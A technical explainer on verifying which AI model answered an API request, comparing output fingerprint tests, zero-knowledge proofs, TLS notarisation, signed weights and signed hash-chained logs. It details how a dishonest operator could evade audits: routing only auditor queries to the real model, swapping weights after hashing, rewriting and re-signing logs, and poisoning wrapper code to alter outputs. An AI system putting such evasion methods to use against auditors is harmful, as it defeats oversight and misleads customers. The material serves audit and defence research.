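# Proving which AI model ran: TLS, signed logs and hardware attestation compared

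## What would prove which AI model gave an answer?

Most people who use a large language model send requests over the internet to a company that runs it. They name the model they want and get text back, usually paying per token (a word or a piece of one). The text carries no reliable mark of the model that wrote it, so a company can charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheap one. Researchers call this model substitution. They have tried to rule it out by studying the answers, proving the computation mathematically, and using hardware that signs reports of the software on a machine.

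Some evidence suggests that substitution happens. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for it in *Model Equality Testing*. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, reports that 11 of the 31 commercial services they checked gave output that did not fit the developer's own weights. Some unofficial resellers look worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints (addresses at which a company offers one model) from three such resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. These results don't prove fraud, because a provider may have updated the weights or compressed them with permission. Zhang and colleagues treat even a fingerprint match as support for a claim about identity, not proof of it.

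### The example and its links

Suppose a provider sells access to Model A but secretly answers with Model B, which costs less to run. A model's weights, the numbers learned in training and stored in files, determine which model it is, and Model B's weights differ from Model A's. Model B may be a smaller model, last year's release, or a quantized version of Model A, with the weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory. The provider is also the operator, the party that runs the machine, so it controls the host, meaning the machine and all the software on it that the operator can change. The verifier, who may be a customer, an auditor or a regulator, sees only the model's output.

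The sentence "Model A gave this answer" makes several claims, including which weights ran, with what settings, and when. A provider can make any one of these claims false while the others stay true. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to save money without changing the model's name: a smaller model, coarser rounding, a cheaper hidden instruction, a smaller reasoning budget, a shortened conversation, or a stored answer to a similar question. Using a smaller model changes the weights, while changing the rounding, hidden instruction or reasoning budget changes the settings. A stored answer was generated at an earlier time.

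| Link | What must be true | What the provider can do if nobody checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The machine loaded Model A's exact files | Load Model B's files under Model A's name |
| Code | The program that took the request ran those files | Load Model A, then forward requests to Model B |
| Settings | Precision, hidden instructions and reasoning budget match the offer | Run Model A with most of its reasoning cut off |
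| Request | The model received the customer's whole request | Drop the early part of a long conversation |
| Answer | The customer received the text the model produced | Let another program replace the text |
| Time | The run took place for this request, now | Return an answer stored last week |

Evidence for one link does not prove the next. For example, a provider can store an exact copy of Model A and never send it a request. Someone other than the operator also has to specify exactly which files count as "Model A", because customers may disagree about whether an 8-bit copy is the same product.

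### Four deceptions

Suppose the verifier asks for records. The provider has four basic ways to hide Model B.

In substitution before signing, Model B answers, but the host writes "Model A" in the record and then signs it. The record was already false when it was signed, so nobody will ever find signs of tampering. In later rewriting, the record is accurate at first, but the provider changes it once an auditor announces a visit. In omission, the provider might hand over a thousand answers from Model A and leave out a million from Model B, which misleads the auditor even though every record is true.

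The last is replay or relay. In a replay, the provider presents genuine evidence from an earlier time, such as last month, when Model A did run. In a relay, it passes the verifier's question to a second machine that runs Model A and presents that machine's evidence as its own.

A defence against one of these may not stop the others. A tamper-proof log, for example, prevents anyone from changing an entry later, but the host can still write the wrong model name in the first place.

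### Hashes, signatures, authentication codes and certificates

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length number computed from data of any size. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. Changing a single weight in Model A's files gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second set of files with the same hash, so a hash can identify the files' exact contents. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) identifies a model this way, using one value computed from hashes over all its weights. But once Model A's hash is public, the provider can print it beside an answer from Model B.

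To make a digital signature, the provider signs a message with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly those bytes. If the signature on "Model A gave answer 17" is valid, the provider will find it hard to deny having signed that message, and no outsider has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the message is true, because the provider can also sign a false one. Song rejects signed receipts as evidence because the signer is the party under suspicion. The provider also keeps the key, so it can later sign a different version.

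A message authentication code lets a receiver check a message using a secret key shared with the sender. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. This is fast, and TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, uses such tags to protect traffic in transit. But if a customer shows a regulator an answer that names Model B and has a valid tag, the regulator cannot tell whether the provider or the customer made it, because both hold the key.

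A certificate is a statement that a public key belongs to a certain company or internet domain, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation whose signatures browsers and other software accept. A company's certificate shows whose key signed "Model A gave answer 17". It doesn't show which model gave the answer, because the provider in the example has the same genuine certificate on the days when Model B answers.

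### What the answers reveal

All of this can be in order even if Model B generated the answers. An alternative is to ignore these records and study the answers themselves.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this against a provider that works to avoid detection. Their provider could quantize the model, mix answers from two models at random, recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the real model, or withhold the technical data an auditor would want. (Sending only the audit questions to the real model is a relay, with answers in place of signed evidence.)

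Cai and colleagues first tested text classifiers, programs trained to recognise a model by its style. Earlier researchers had used them to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in one series with around 80%. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four open models to separate the originals from 8-bit copies. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Asking a model for its name also helped little. The replies gave a family name at best and almost never the correct size, and a hidden instruction to pose as Llama usually worked.

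Then came the test of Gao, Liang and Guestrin. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the suspect service and from a trusted copy of Model A, and measures how far the two collections differ:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the service, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the trusted copy, and $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both sources are the same model, answers agree across the two collections as often as within them, and the value is close to zero. To judge whether an observed value is too large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the collections many times and recomputes the value each time. For the smaller models, the test detected an 8-bit copy less than a fifth of the time. It detected 8-bit copies of the larger models more often, but when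 the provider mixed answers so that one in five came from the 8-bit copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the test's false-alarm rate.

Some services return, along with their text, log-probabilities, which record how likely each token was under the model. An auditor with a copy of Model A can compute the same numbers and compare them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues rated this the strongest of the software methods. However, identical weights gave slightly different numbers on different graphics processors and under different serving software. Even with random sampling switched off, the services' outputs never exactly matched those of a local copy across 100 prompts. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned no log-probabilities. The paper's conference abstract calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable".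 The researchers favour attestation, in which hardware signs a report of the software a machine has loaded.

### The replies of 2026

That verdict looks too harsh for a careless provider but roughly right for a careful one. Much depends on how similar Model B is to Model A.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, published by a machine-learning conference in 2026) describes a more sensitive test that uses ordinary prompts. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and 100 from a local copy of Model A. The local copy then ranks the possible next tokens by likelihood at each point in every answer. An answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens it actually used. If the service runs Model A, its score should be equally likely to fall anywhere among the other 100. If its scores cluster at one end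 over many prompts, something has changed. The auditor needs one paid request per prompt, and the provider has trouble detecting these requests because they look like normal traffic.

The test detected larger changes to a model better than smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues averaged its power (the chance that it flags a real substitution) over every mixing rate from none to all. For 4-bit copies, the average power was 0.64 with a Llama model and 0.39 with a Gemma model, compared with 0.63 and 0.21 for the older test. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, it was 0.05, the same as the false-alarm rate. They had not tried the test on a provider who knows how it works. The test also needs a local copy of the model, so it works only for models with public weights.

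Honest providers also make substitution harder to detect, because they choose their own sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into each token), add hidden instructions and penalise repetition, mostly without telling anyone. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) recalibrated both tests to tolerate such variation. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers coming from a substitute model, neither test detected any substitution. The company team had adapted these rival methods itself, so the result calls for a little caution, but a test that tolerates more honest variation also misses more cheating.

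Their own method first fits one temperature to the whole batch of answers to account for shifts caused by settings, then counts the individual answers that still look unusual for Model A. At the same 10%, it had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, for under 16 cents in API charges per audit. In one of the failures, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform. On long answers, the power there never rose above 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. One endpoint that openly adds its own instructions triggered an alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

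Bruckner used much less text. Models asked for a random number between 1 and 100 don't answer randomly. Over thirty tries, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models and used the distribution of one-word answers as a fingerprint. When the check was set to reject genuine models as often as it accepted impostors, both error rates were 7.3%. An audit of 240 one-word questions costs a few cents at most. However, the genuine cases compared two halves of the same model's answers. When the reference came from a different provider of the same model, reliability fell from 0.97 to 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study also had to exclude models that always reason before they answer.

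Bruckner claims only that cheating becomes more expensive, not that the method gives a cryptographic guarantee. A provider that recognises the published questions gains little, because an auditor can reword them endlessly. But the provider could send every request that allows only a few tokens of output to the real Model A, at almost no cost.

The best opposing result comes from *KBF* (2026), which fingerprints a model by the limits of its knowledge. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions and rejected none of the 16 honest controls. That is strong evidence against resellers who replace the whole model with a cheaper one, but the method needs an official service that the auditor trusts as a reference. If the provider in the example is Model A's own developer and keeps the weights secret, there is no independent reference.

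Outputs also depend on more than a model's weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that text alone distinguished two providers of the same named model, perfectly in one case and weakly in another. The providers declared different numerical precision, so that or another part of the set-up may explain the difference. Many services now return instructions for software tools instead of prose, which leaves less text to test. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies this as a weakness in earlier audits.

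Even a flawless audit test would describe only a batch of answers from a certain period. A customer who wants to know whether Model A produced one particular answer, such as a loan refusal or a misread scan, would get a probability. That probability would stay high if the provider substituted another model rarely, or only after the audit.

### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof of inference can show which weights produced a single answer, without requiring trust in the host. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a value that fixes them without revealing them. With an answer, it can then send a proof that the committed weights, run through a declared design on this request, produce this output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Generating these proofs is slow. Wang projects about 14 minutes of sequential proving for GPT-2 Small, a model of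 124 million weights, and puts live conversation out of scope. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens with a system called zkLLM and a model of 7 billion weights, 341 times as long as a plain run, though this comes from a single measurement. Proving is getting faster: *Sable* (2026) reports 40 to 64 times less proving time per weight and token than zkLLM, partly because of a faster graphics processor, but does not keep the weights hidden. Song adds that full proofs of this kind usually concern an integer approximation of the model, while customers get answers from the floating-point original. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can also commit to secret weights that formally fit the declared design but compute only what a much smaller model would. Every proof about them will be valid, because the proof ties the answer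 to whatever the provider committed to. If Model A's weights are public, the verifier can rule this out by computing the commitment from the real files and comparing it with the provider's.

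## What do a TLS connection and a company's certificate prove about the model?

Proofs of inference are still too slow for live conversation, so the only evidence most customers have is the encrypted connection and company certificate that come with any secure web request. Both are part of TLS (Transport Layer Security). *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, lists three protections that TLS should provide even against an attacker who controls the entire network. The client learns which server it has reached, outsiders cannot read the data the two exchange, and outsiders cannot change that data unnoticed. In the example, however, the provider runs the server, and TLS does not protect a customer from the server itself.

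### One signature per connection

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys and the server proves its identity. After that they exchange data in units called records. Suppose a customer's program connects to the provider to put a question to Model A. With a full handshake, the connection goes like this:

1. The client sends a random number, a list of the protocol versions and algorithms it supports, and a key share, which is the public half of a key made for this connection.
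2. The server picks the algorithms and sends back a key share of its own. Both sides compute the same secret keys from the two shares and encrypt everything from here on.
3. The server sends some further settings and then its certificate, which links a long-term public key to the provider's domain.
4. The server signs a hash of the handshake so far, using the private key that matches the certificate.
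5. Each side sends an authentication code computed over the handshake. This confirms that both have the same keys and that nobody has altered the earlier messages.
6. The client sends its question, and the server sends the answer.

One common way to do step 2 is Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Both sides start from the same public number $g$, in an arithmetic where powers are easy to compute and hard to undo. The client picks a secret $a$ and sends $g^a$, and the server picks a secret $b$ and sends $g^b$. Each then raises what it received to its own secret power:

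$$(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^{ab}$$

An eavesdropper sees $g^a$ and $g^b$ but has no practical way to get $g^{ab}$, from which the two sides derive their keys.

The server signs only once, in step 4. According to the documentation of purecrypto, an open-source cryptography library, the server proves that it holds the certified key by signing a digest of the handshake transcript. That transcript includes the client's random number and both key shares, so nobody can reuse a signature from an earlier connection, and the customer knows that it shares the new keys with the provider rather than with someone in between. But the server signs before the customer has asked anything, so the signature doesn't cover any answer, and none of the handshake messages identifies a model.

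Some connections have no signature. A client that returns to the same server can resume with a key from an earlier connection, and the server proves its identity by knowing that key. A customer who asks Model A a thousand questions in a day might receive only one signature, made before the first question.

### What the customer can show to someone else

In step 6, each side splits its data into records, encrypts each one and attaches a tag, called a message authentication code, that only a holder of the shared keys can compute. Because both sides hold these keys, the customer can use the tags to check that a message came from the other side, but a regulator can't use them to tell which side wrote it.

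A customer can't prove what the company sent by handing over the whole session, even with its keys and genuine handshake signature. After the connection closed, the customer could have discarded the real reply, written a new one containing "model: B", encrypted it and computed a valid tag. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) points out that a client can forge any TLS session data this way.

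Cryptographers call the missing property non-repudiation, which means that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. *TLS-N*, a 2018 conference paper by Ritzdorf, Wüst and colleagues, separates non-repudiation of origin (the server sent this answer) from non-repudiation of conversation (the server sent this answer to that question). Someone buying answers from a model needs non-repudiation of conversation, because a signed "yes" means little without the question, and the request also names the model the customer was paying for.

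### Getting the server to sign the content

TLS-N is an extension to TLS 1.3 under which the server signs what it has sent and received. The server computes a hash $h_i$ for each record, covering its content, its length and which side sent it. It then folds each new hash into a running value:

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1}, h_i)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function and $c_i$ stands for the whole conversation up to record $i$. The full formula also includes a fixed marker. When the client asks for evidence, the server uses its TLS private key to sign the final $c_i$, two timestamps and a few settings. Changing any word in the conversation would change that final value and invalidate the signature. The server has to store only one hash during the conversation, and the extra delay was under 1.5 milliseconds per request for replies of up to 10 kilobytes.

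An older proposal tried to avoid even this work by chaining the tags TLS already computes and signing the last one. Ritzdorf and colleagues show that this fails because a third party needs the session's keys to check the tags, and anyone with those keys can construct a different conversation that ends in the same tag.

The client also must not be able to choose when signing starts. One earlier extension, TLS Evidence, allowed this. A dishonest customer could request Model B, switch signing on, request Model A, and switch signing off as soon as Model B's reply arrived. The signed part would show a request for Model A followed by an answer from Model B, so an honest provider would appear to have swapped the models. TLS-N prevents this by making the signature cover everything after the handshake.

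Customers can still keep parts of a request private, such as an access key. TLS-N can cut each record into chunks, 16 bytes long in most of the tests, and hash each chunk with its own random value. The customer can then blank out the key and reveal the rest, and the regulator can see that something is missing and how long it was.

Ritzdorf and colleagues assume that the server keeps its private key safe, doesn't sign arbitrary statements, and produces accurate content and timestamps. That is reasonable for a stock-price feed, where the reader already trusts the exchange. In the example, however, these assumptions rule out the fraud in question, since the provider would sign a reply that falsely says "model: A".

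TLS-N also shows the provider which customers are collecting evidence before they ask anything, because the client requests the extension in its opening message. The provider could give those customers Model A and everyone else Model B, much as the evasive provider studied by Cai and colleagues sent only an auditor's questions to the real model. The extension also works only if the provider installs it. Zhang, Maram and colleagues object to all schemes of this type because the server's owner decides which data users can prove, and can refuse.

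### Splitting the client's keys

The alternative is to leave the server as it is and stop the customer from holding the complete keys. TLSNotary, an open-source project, began in April 2013 with a post by Dan Smidt on a Bitcoin forum. He wanted to let people prove to strangers that they had made a bank transfer. In the first version, an auditor took part in the customer's session and withheld the key for the server's tags. The auditor released the key only after the customer had received the encrypted reply and sent the auditor a hash of it. The customer could then forge a reply, but it would not match the hash.

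This relied on how TLS 1.0 and 1.1 derived their keys, and it stopped working when websites moved to version 1.2. Zhang, Maram and colleagues then published DECO, which works with versions 1.2 and 1.3. Partly in response, a new team began rebuilding TLSNotary in 2022. Both systems use multi-party computation, techniques for calculating a result from several people's secrets without any of them revealing their own.

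The customer and the verifier jointly act as the TLS client. During the handshake they compute the session keys together, so that each has a share and neither can forge a record alone. They also encrypt the question together. In DECO, the customer then sends the verifier a commitment to the reply it received, after which the verifier can safely hand over its share. To the server, they look like one ordinary client. TLSNotary requires no change to the server or to the TLS protocol, which is useful for an audit because the provider gets no notice that might lead it to change its behavior. A slow handshake might still reveal the audit. Zhang, Maram and colleagues measured 2.85 seconds for the handshake and 2.52 seconds for the joint computation on the query, using TLS 1.2 over a wide-area network.

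The customer can choose how much of the reply to reveal, or prove a statement about it in zero knowledge, which took another 3 to 13 seconds in DECO's test applications. A revealed excerpt could be quoted out of context. This is easy with an AI service, because a customer could ask Model A to write "model: B" in its answer, then reveal only those characters, which really did come from the provider's server. DECO therefore also requires the customer to prove that the excerpt is in the right part of the reply's structure, in this case the field that names the model and not the text of the answer.

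If the regulator acted as the verifier during the session, it can rely on what it saw. If an independent notary was the verifier and signed a statement afterwards, the regulator has to trust that the notary didn't collude with the customer, because together they held the whole key and could have invented the session. Nobody can notarise a session after it has ended, so a customer who becomes suspicious later can't collect this evidence for that session.

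### A notarised reply that names Model A

Suppose a customer requests Model A in a session with an honest notary. The provider's software sends the question to Model B and returns its answer with the field "model: A", perhaps copied from the request. The notary correctly certifies that a server with a valid certificate for the provider's domain sent this reply to this request, but the certification doesn't show that Model B wrote the answer.

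Zhang, Maram and colleagues explicitly assume that the server is honest and treat its response as the truth. Their cryptography works as intended, but it proves only that the bytes came from that website. The field naming the model is still the provider's own claim. Notarisation stops the provider from disowning that claim or editing the customer's copy later, but the provider can swap the model before signing as easily as it could without a notary.

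I would not call notarisation useless, though, because it fills a gap in the output tests.

An auditor who accuses a provider based on a statistical test has to convince other people that the answers are genuine, because the provider can claim that the auditor made some of them up. Notarising the answers rules out that defence. Bruckner's audit of 240 one-word questions would take about 21 minutes at DECO's 2019 speeds, even with a new connection for every question. The evidence about the model would still come from the statistical test, which would have the same error rates.

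### Where the connection ends

The server that holds the certificate is often not the machine that runs the model. A large service usually has a load balancer, which accepts connections for the domain and spreads the requests over many machines. If TLS ends there, the load balancer decrypts the question, picks a machine to answer it, and encrypts the answer that comes back. The customer's connection is equally secure whether that machine runs Model A or Model B, and the handshake and records don't reveal which, even if the model changes from one request to the next.

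A certificate proves even less about the model when the customer goes through a reseller. It names the reseller's domain, and TLS protects the question only as far as the reseller. The reseller may then forward the question over a second TLS connection to Model A's developer, or run something else on a rented machine. The resellers that failed the fingerprint checks of Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could have had valid certificates. Ritzdorf and colleagues assume for TLS-N that no such intermediary intercepts the connection, but that assumption will often be false in commercial AI services.

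Some systems try to close the gap by tying the TLS key to hardware attestation, so that the connection ends inside measured software. The customer can't tell from ordinary TLS whether the connection ends there.

### What a certificate authority checks

Before it issues an ordinary web certificate, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. Typically it gives the applicant a random value to publish at a certain address on the website or in the domain's public DNS records, then checks that the value is there. For some certificates, it also checks that the company named in the certificate legally exists. It then signs the certificate, which has an expiry date.

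The certificate authority never inspects the applicant's machines, so it doesn't know whether the domain hosts a language model. It also issues the certificate before the customer sends any requests. Even if an authority agreed to write "serves Model A" into a certificate, it could only repeat what the provider had told it. A company can also install the same certificate and private key on many machines, so the certificate doesn't identify a particular computer.

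Rescorla leaves the interpretation of certificates to the designers of each application. Web browsers check that the certificate is in date, that it matches the domain the user asked for, and that a chain of signatures leads back to an authority they accept. These checks rule out an impostor posing as the provider, but in the example the provider is who it claims to be.

### Signed model files

A company can also use a certificate to sign the model's files. With Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software, a developer logs in with an existing online identity and gets a certificate linking that identity to a signing key. The developer's tools hash each file, list the hashes in a statement and sign the statement. The signature goes into a public log. A user who downloads the files hashes them again and compares the results with the signed list. If everything matches, the user knows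 which identity signed the files and that nobody has changed them since.

This check is what someone who downloads Model A and runs it at home needs, but it proves very little to a provider's customer. The provider may have Model A on its disk with a valid signature and never load it. Model B may also have a valid signature, if it is last year's release from the same developer. An honest provider that has quantized the model itself can fail the check, because the quantized copy has different bytes and doesn't match the developer's signature. If the weights are secret, the customer can't hash them.

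A signature check at download also leaves a long interval in which the files can change. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) move the check to when the weights are loaded into GPU memory. They argue for checking files before every use, citing an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged models inside the company.

Speed is the main obstacle. A standard hash works through a file from start to finish, and GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. Newer hardware can also load weights from storage directly into the graphics processor, bypassing software on the main processor. Sentry hashes the weights on the graphics processor. It cuts them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once, then combines the hashes in pairs repeatedly until one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Sentry compares the final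 hash with the one the developer signed.

A model's layers are scattered across memory, and Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways to handle this. Copying all the layers into one continuous area needed as much extra memory as the model itself, 8,623 megabytes for GPT2-XL. Hashing each layer separately needed only 54 megabytes and was usually the slowest method, but it shows which layers have changed, which is useful when someone has retrained part of a model. The best method left the layers in place and used a lookup table to find them. It also needed 54 megabytes and ran between 11 and 269 times as fast as the ordinary Sigstore procedure running on a CPU.

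The 269 figure comes from the largest model with SHA3, a hash function that ordinary processors compute slowly. With SHA-256, for which many processors have special instructions, the three methods ranged from barely faster to about 30 times as fast. The largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested was GPT2-XL, which is much smaller than the models companies now sell. Still, the results make it hard to argue that checking weights at every load takes too long.

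Sentry would catch Model B only if the provider ran the check honestly. Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever runs the check is honest and that the attacker tampers with the files before they reach the graphics processor. In the example, the provider runs the check, so it could skip the check, run it on Model A and then load Model B, or write a program that always prints "verified". Gan and Ghodsi mention protected areas on graphics processors as a way to relax the assumption, but in that case the evidence would come from attestation rather than from the signature on the files.

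### Templates and wrappers

Even a check carried out honestly covers only the files that someone signed. A working service also has wrapper code, which builds the prompt, passes it to the model and tidies up the answer, and configuration files, which control settings such as sampling and routing. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied what an attacker can do by changing these without changing the weights.

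Their attacker publishes a genuine model with a doctored wrapper and configuration file. The wrapper contains harmless-looking text, and the configuration file contains two hashes. When the service runs, the wrapper checks whether its hidden text matches the first hash, which depends on a secret key, and whether its code matches the second. If both match, it alters the model's answer. In most of the tests, it did this by adding a visible banner. Neither file looks suspicious by itself, so a scanner that reads them one at a time has little to find.

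With no defence, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases on five main models. When the weights, containers or packages were signed but the wrapper and configuration were not, it still appeared in 75% to 82%. The drop is puzzling because verifying unaltered weights shouldn't affect a wrapper. Arif and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to how the outputs were displayed, parsed and filtered, so the figures are weak evidence about the effect of signing. Whatever the exact percentages, a signature cannot protect a file it doesn't cover. Signing the full bundle, including the wrapper and configuration, blocks the attack because any change to either file then invalidates the signature.

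Accuracy tests mostly did not detect the change. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 13.67% to 13.38%, and scores on most of the other tasks changed by less than a percentage point. The attack also worked with GPT-5.4-mini, a closed model whose weights the attacker never had, because the wrapper sits between the model and the user.

Arif and colleagues used harmless alterations and did not try swapping models. But a wrapper that can rewrite an answer can also redirect the question, so the provider in the example could use one to forward requests to Model B while Model A's signed weights stay unchanged in memory. Signing the full bundle would let an honest company detect such a wrapper if it had downloaded one from a stranger. It wouldn't help the provider's customers, who never see the files and have only the provider's word that anyone checked them.

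## What does a signed log prove when the operator controls the machine that signs?

A provider can at least put its word in writing. Its serving software, the program that takes in requests and runs the model, can write a record of every answer and sign it with the provider's private key. This is log signing. A record might have four fields:

| Field | Example | Can the customer check it? |
|---|---|---|
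| Model | "Model A" | No |
| Request | Hash of the question | Yes, by hashing the question they sent |
| Answer | Hash of the text | Yes, by hashing the text they received |
| Time | 10:00:01 | Roughly, against their own clock |

The signature covers all four fields. A regulator can check it with only the public key, so a customer can't forge a record as they could a TLS session. The customer can check every field except the name of the model they are paying for.

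### A false name and a switched file

The easiest fraud is to swap the model before the log is signed. The operator enters "Model A" in the serving software's settings but loads Model B, and every later signature check succeeds.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that records the actions of AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as file editors and web services. The software signs the record of each run, gets a timestamp from an outside service and enters the record in an append-only log. Its verification rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested. But he warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it.

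A provider might offer a hash of the weights file instead of only a name. The serving software would compute the hash at start-up and copy it into each record. But the operator controls which file the software finds, and could save Model B's weights under Model A's file name before the software computes the hash. The records would then contain Model B's hash next to the words "Model A". A verifier who got Model A's hash from an independent source would notice the mismatch, but one who got it from the provider's website might not, because the provider could publish Model B's hash there as Model A's.

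If Model A's weights are public, the verifier can compute their true hash, so the operator has to time the switch. It leaves Model A's weights in place while the software computes the hash, then replaces them with Model B's before the software loads the model. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Every record then contains Model A's true hash, although Model B answers. Hashing the weights in GPU memory, as Gan and Ghodsi do, closes the gap on an honest host. An operator that can edit the serving software doesn't need to switch any files, because it can paste Model A's hash into every record.

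### Rewriting a chain of three records

Now suppose that some of the records were accurate and the operator regrets it. If the software signs each record separately, the operator can edit one and sign it again. A hash chain, which Haber and Stornetta introduced for timestamping and TLS-N uses within a single session, can tie a whole log together. Each link $h_i$ covers the previous link and the new record $r_i$:

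$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Take three records from a morning on which Model B gave two of the three answers:

| Record | Model that ran | Model named in the record |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | B | A |
| $r_2$ | B | B |
| $r_3$ | A | A |

Record $r_1$ was false from the start. An engineer then corrected the setting, so $r_2$ is accurate, and so is $r_3$. Starting from a fixed value $h_0$, the software computes:

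$$h_1 = H(h_0, r_1), \quad h_2 = H(h_1, r_2), \quad h_3 = H(h_2, r_3)$$

It signs $h_3$, the head of the chain. A week later an auditor announces a visit, and the operator replaces $r_2$ with $r_2'$, which names Model A. The value $h_1$ stays as it was, but the operator has to recompute the rest:

$$h_2' = H(h_1, r_2'), \quad h_3' = H(h_2', r_3)$$

An intruder without access to the key could go no further, because the existing signature covers $h_3$ and isn't valid for $h_3'$. The operator has the key, so it signs $h_3'$ and deletes the old values. The auditor receives three records, a correct chain and a valid signature. Rewriting a longer log is no harder in principle, since the operator only has to compute more hashes.

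The auditor can detect the rewrite if the provider published $h_3$ on the day, somewhere it can't edit, such as a public archive or the auditor's mailbox. The auditor recomputes the chain from the records, gets $h_3'$, and sees that it differs from the published $h_3$. To avoid detection, the provider would need a false record that hashes to the same value as the true one, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. If the provider had published only $h_1$, it could still rewrite $r_2$ and $r_3$ undetected.

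Publication does not expose the false name in $r_1$. That name went into $h_1$ and from there into $h_3$, so the auditor's recomputation matches. The published value proves that the record has read "Model A" since that morning, even though Model B gave the answer.

### How many records the operator can still change

The operator can rewrite any record that it has written since the last publication, unless someone outside already holds a signed copy. The largest number of such records is the rate of writing multiplied by the interval between publications. At one record a second with hourly publication, that is

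$$1 \times 3{,}600 = 3{,}600 \text{ records.}$$

The number of answers the operator can rewrite falls to zero at each publication and grows until the next. For a service that gives one answer a second and publishes hourly, it reaches 3,600 and averages about 1,800. Publishing every minute cuts the maximum to 60. A service that gives a thousand answers a second and publishes hourly could rewrite up to 3.6 million.

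Amazon Web Services (AWS) CloudTrail logs activity in customers' cloud accounts. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail hashes every log file it delivers, and each hour it signs a digest file listing the hashes from the past hour. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that each digest also contains the previous one's signature, so the digests form a chain. An account holder can then verify that nobody has changed or deleted a log file, or that AWS delivered none in a given period.

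AWS holds the signing key and the account holder doesn't, so if the provider in the example rents its machines from AWS, it can't re-sign an edited CloudTrail log. The provider's own log lacks that separation. CloudTrail's digests still wouldn't prove which model answered, because they protect records of calls to AWS but, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out, not the prompts and answers of an agent's run.

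If the operator sends each customer their signed record with the answer, it has almost no time to rewrite that record without leaving evidence. After that, the customer's copy and any rewritten version will conflict, and both will carry the company's valid signature. Detecting the change requires the customer to keep their copy and someone to compare it with the operator's version.

### Keys that the machine destroys

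Another approach is to make the old keys disappear. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a 1998 conference paper, describe a machine that keeps a log and may later fall into an attacker's hands. At the start it shares a secret key $A_0$ with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code over the newest link of the hash chain, then replaces the key with its own hash. Leaving out a fixed label, the two steps are:

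$$Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(h_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$$

The machine then erases $A_j$. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an attacker who takes over after record 500 finds $A_{501}$ but can't recover the 500 keys before it. If he edits record 200, he can't compute the matching code. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The trusted machine still has $A_0$, so it can recompute every key and check the whole log.

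Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an attacker controls the machine, he can make it log whatever he wants. Cryptography can't stop him from deleting records either. It can only reveal the deletion the next time the machine contacts the trusted one. Preventing deletion takes something physical, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

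In the example, the attacker is the operator, who has controlled the machine since before the first record. The scheme relies on the machine erasing its old keys, but a dishonest operator can copy $A_0$ on the first day, recompute every later key and produce a correct code for any record. One possible use that Schneier and Kelsey list is a computer run by a barely trusted person who may want to alter past records. That would need something to stop the person from copying the early keys.

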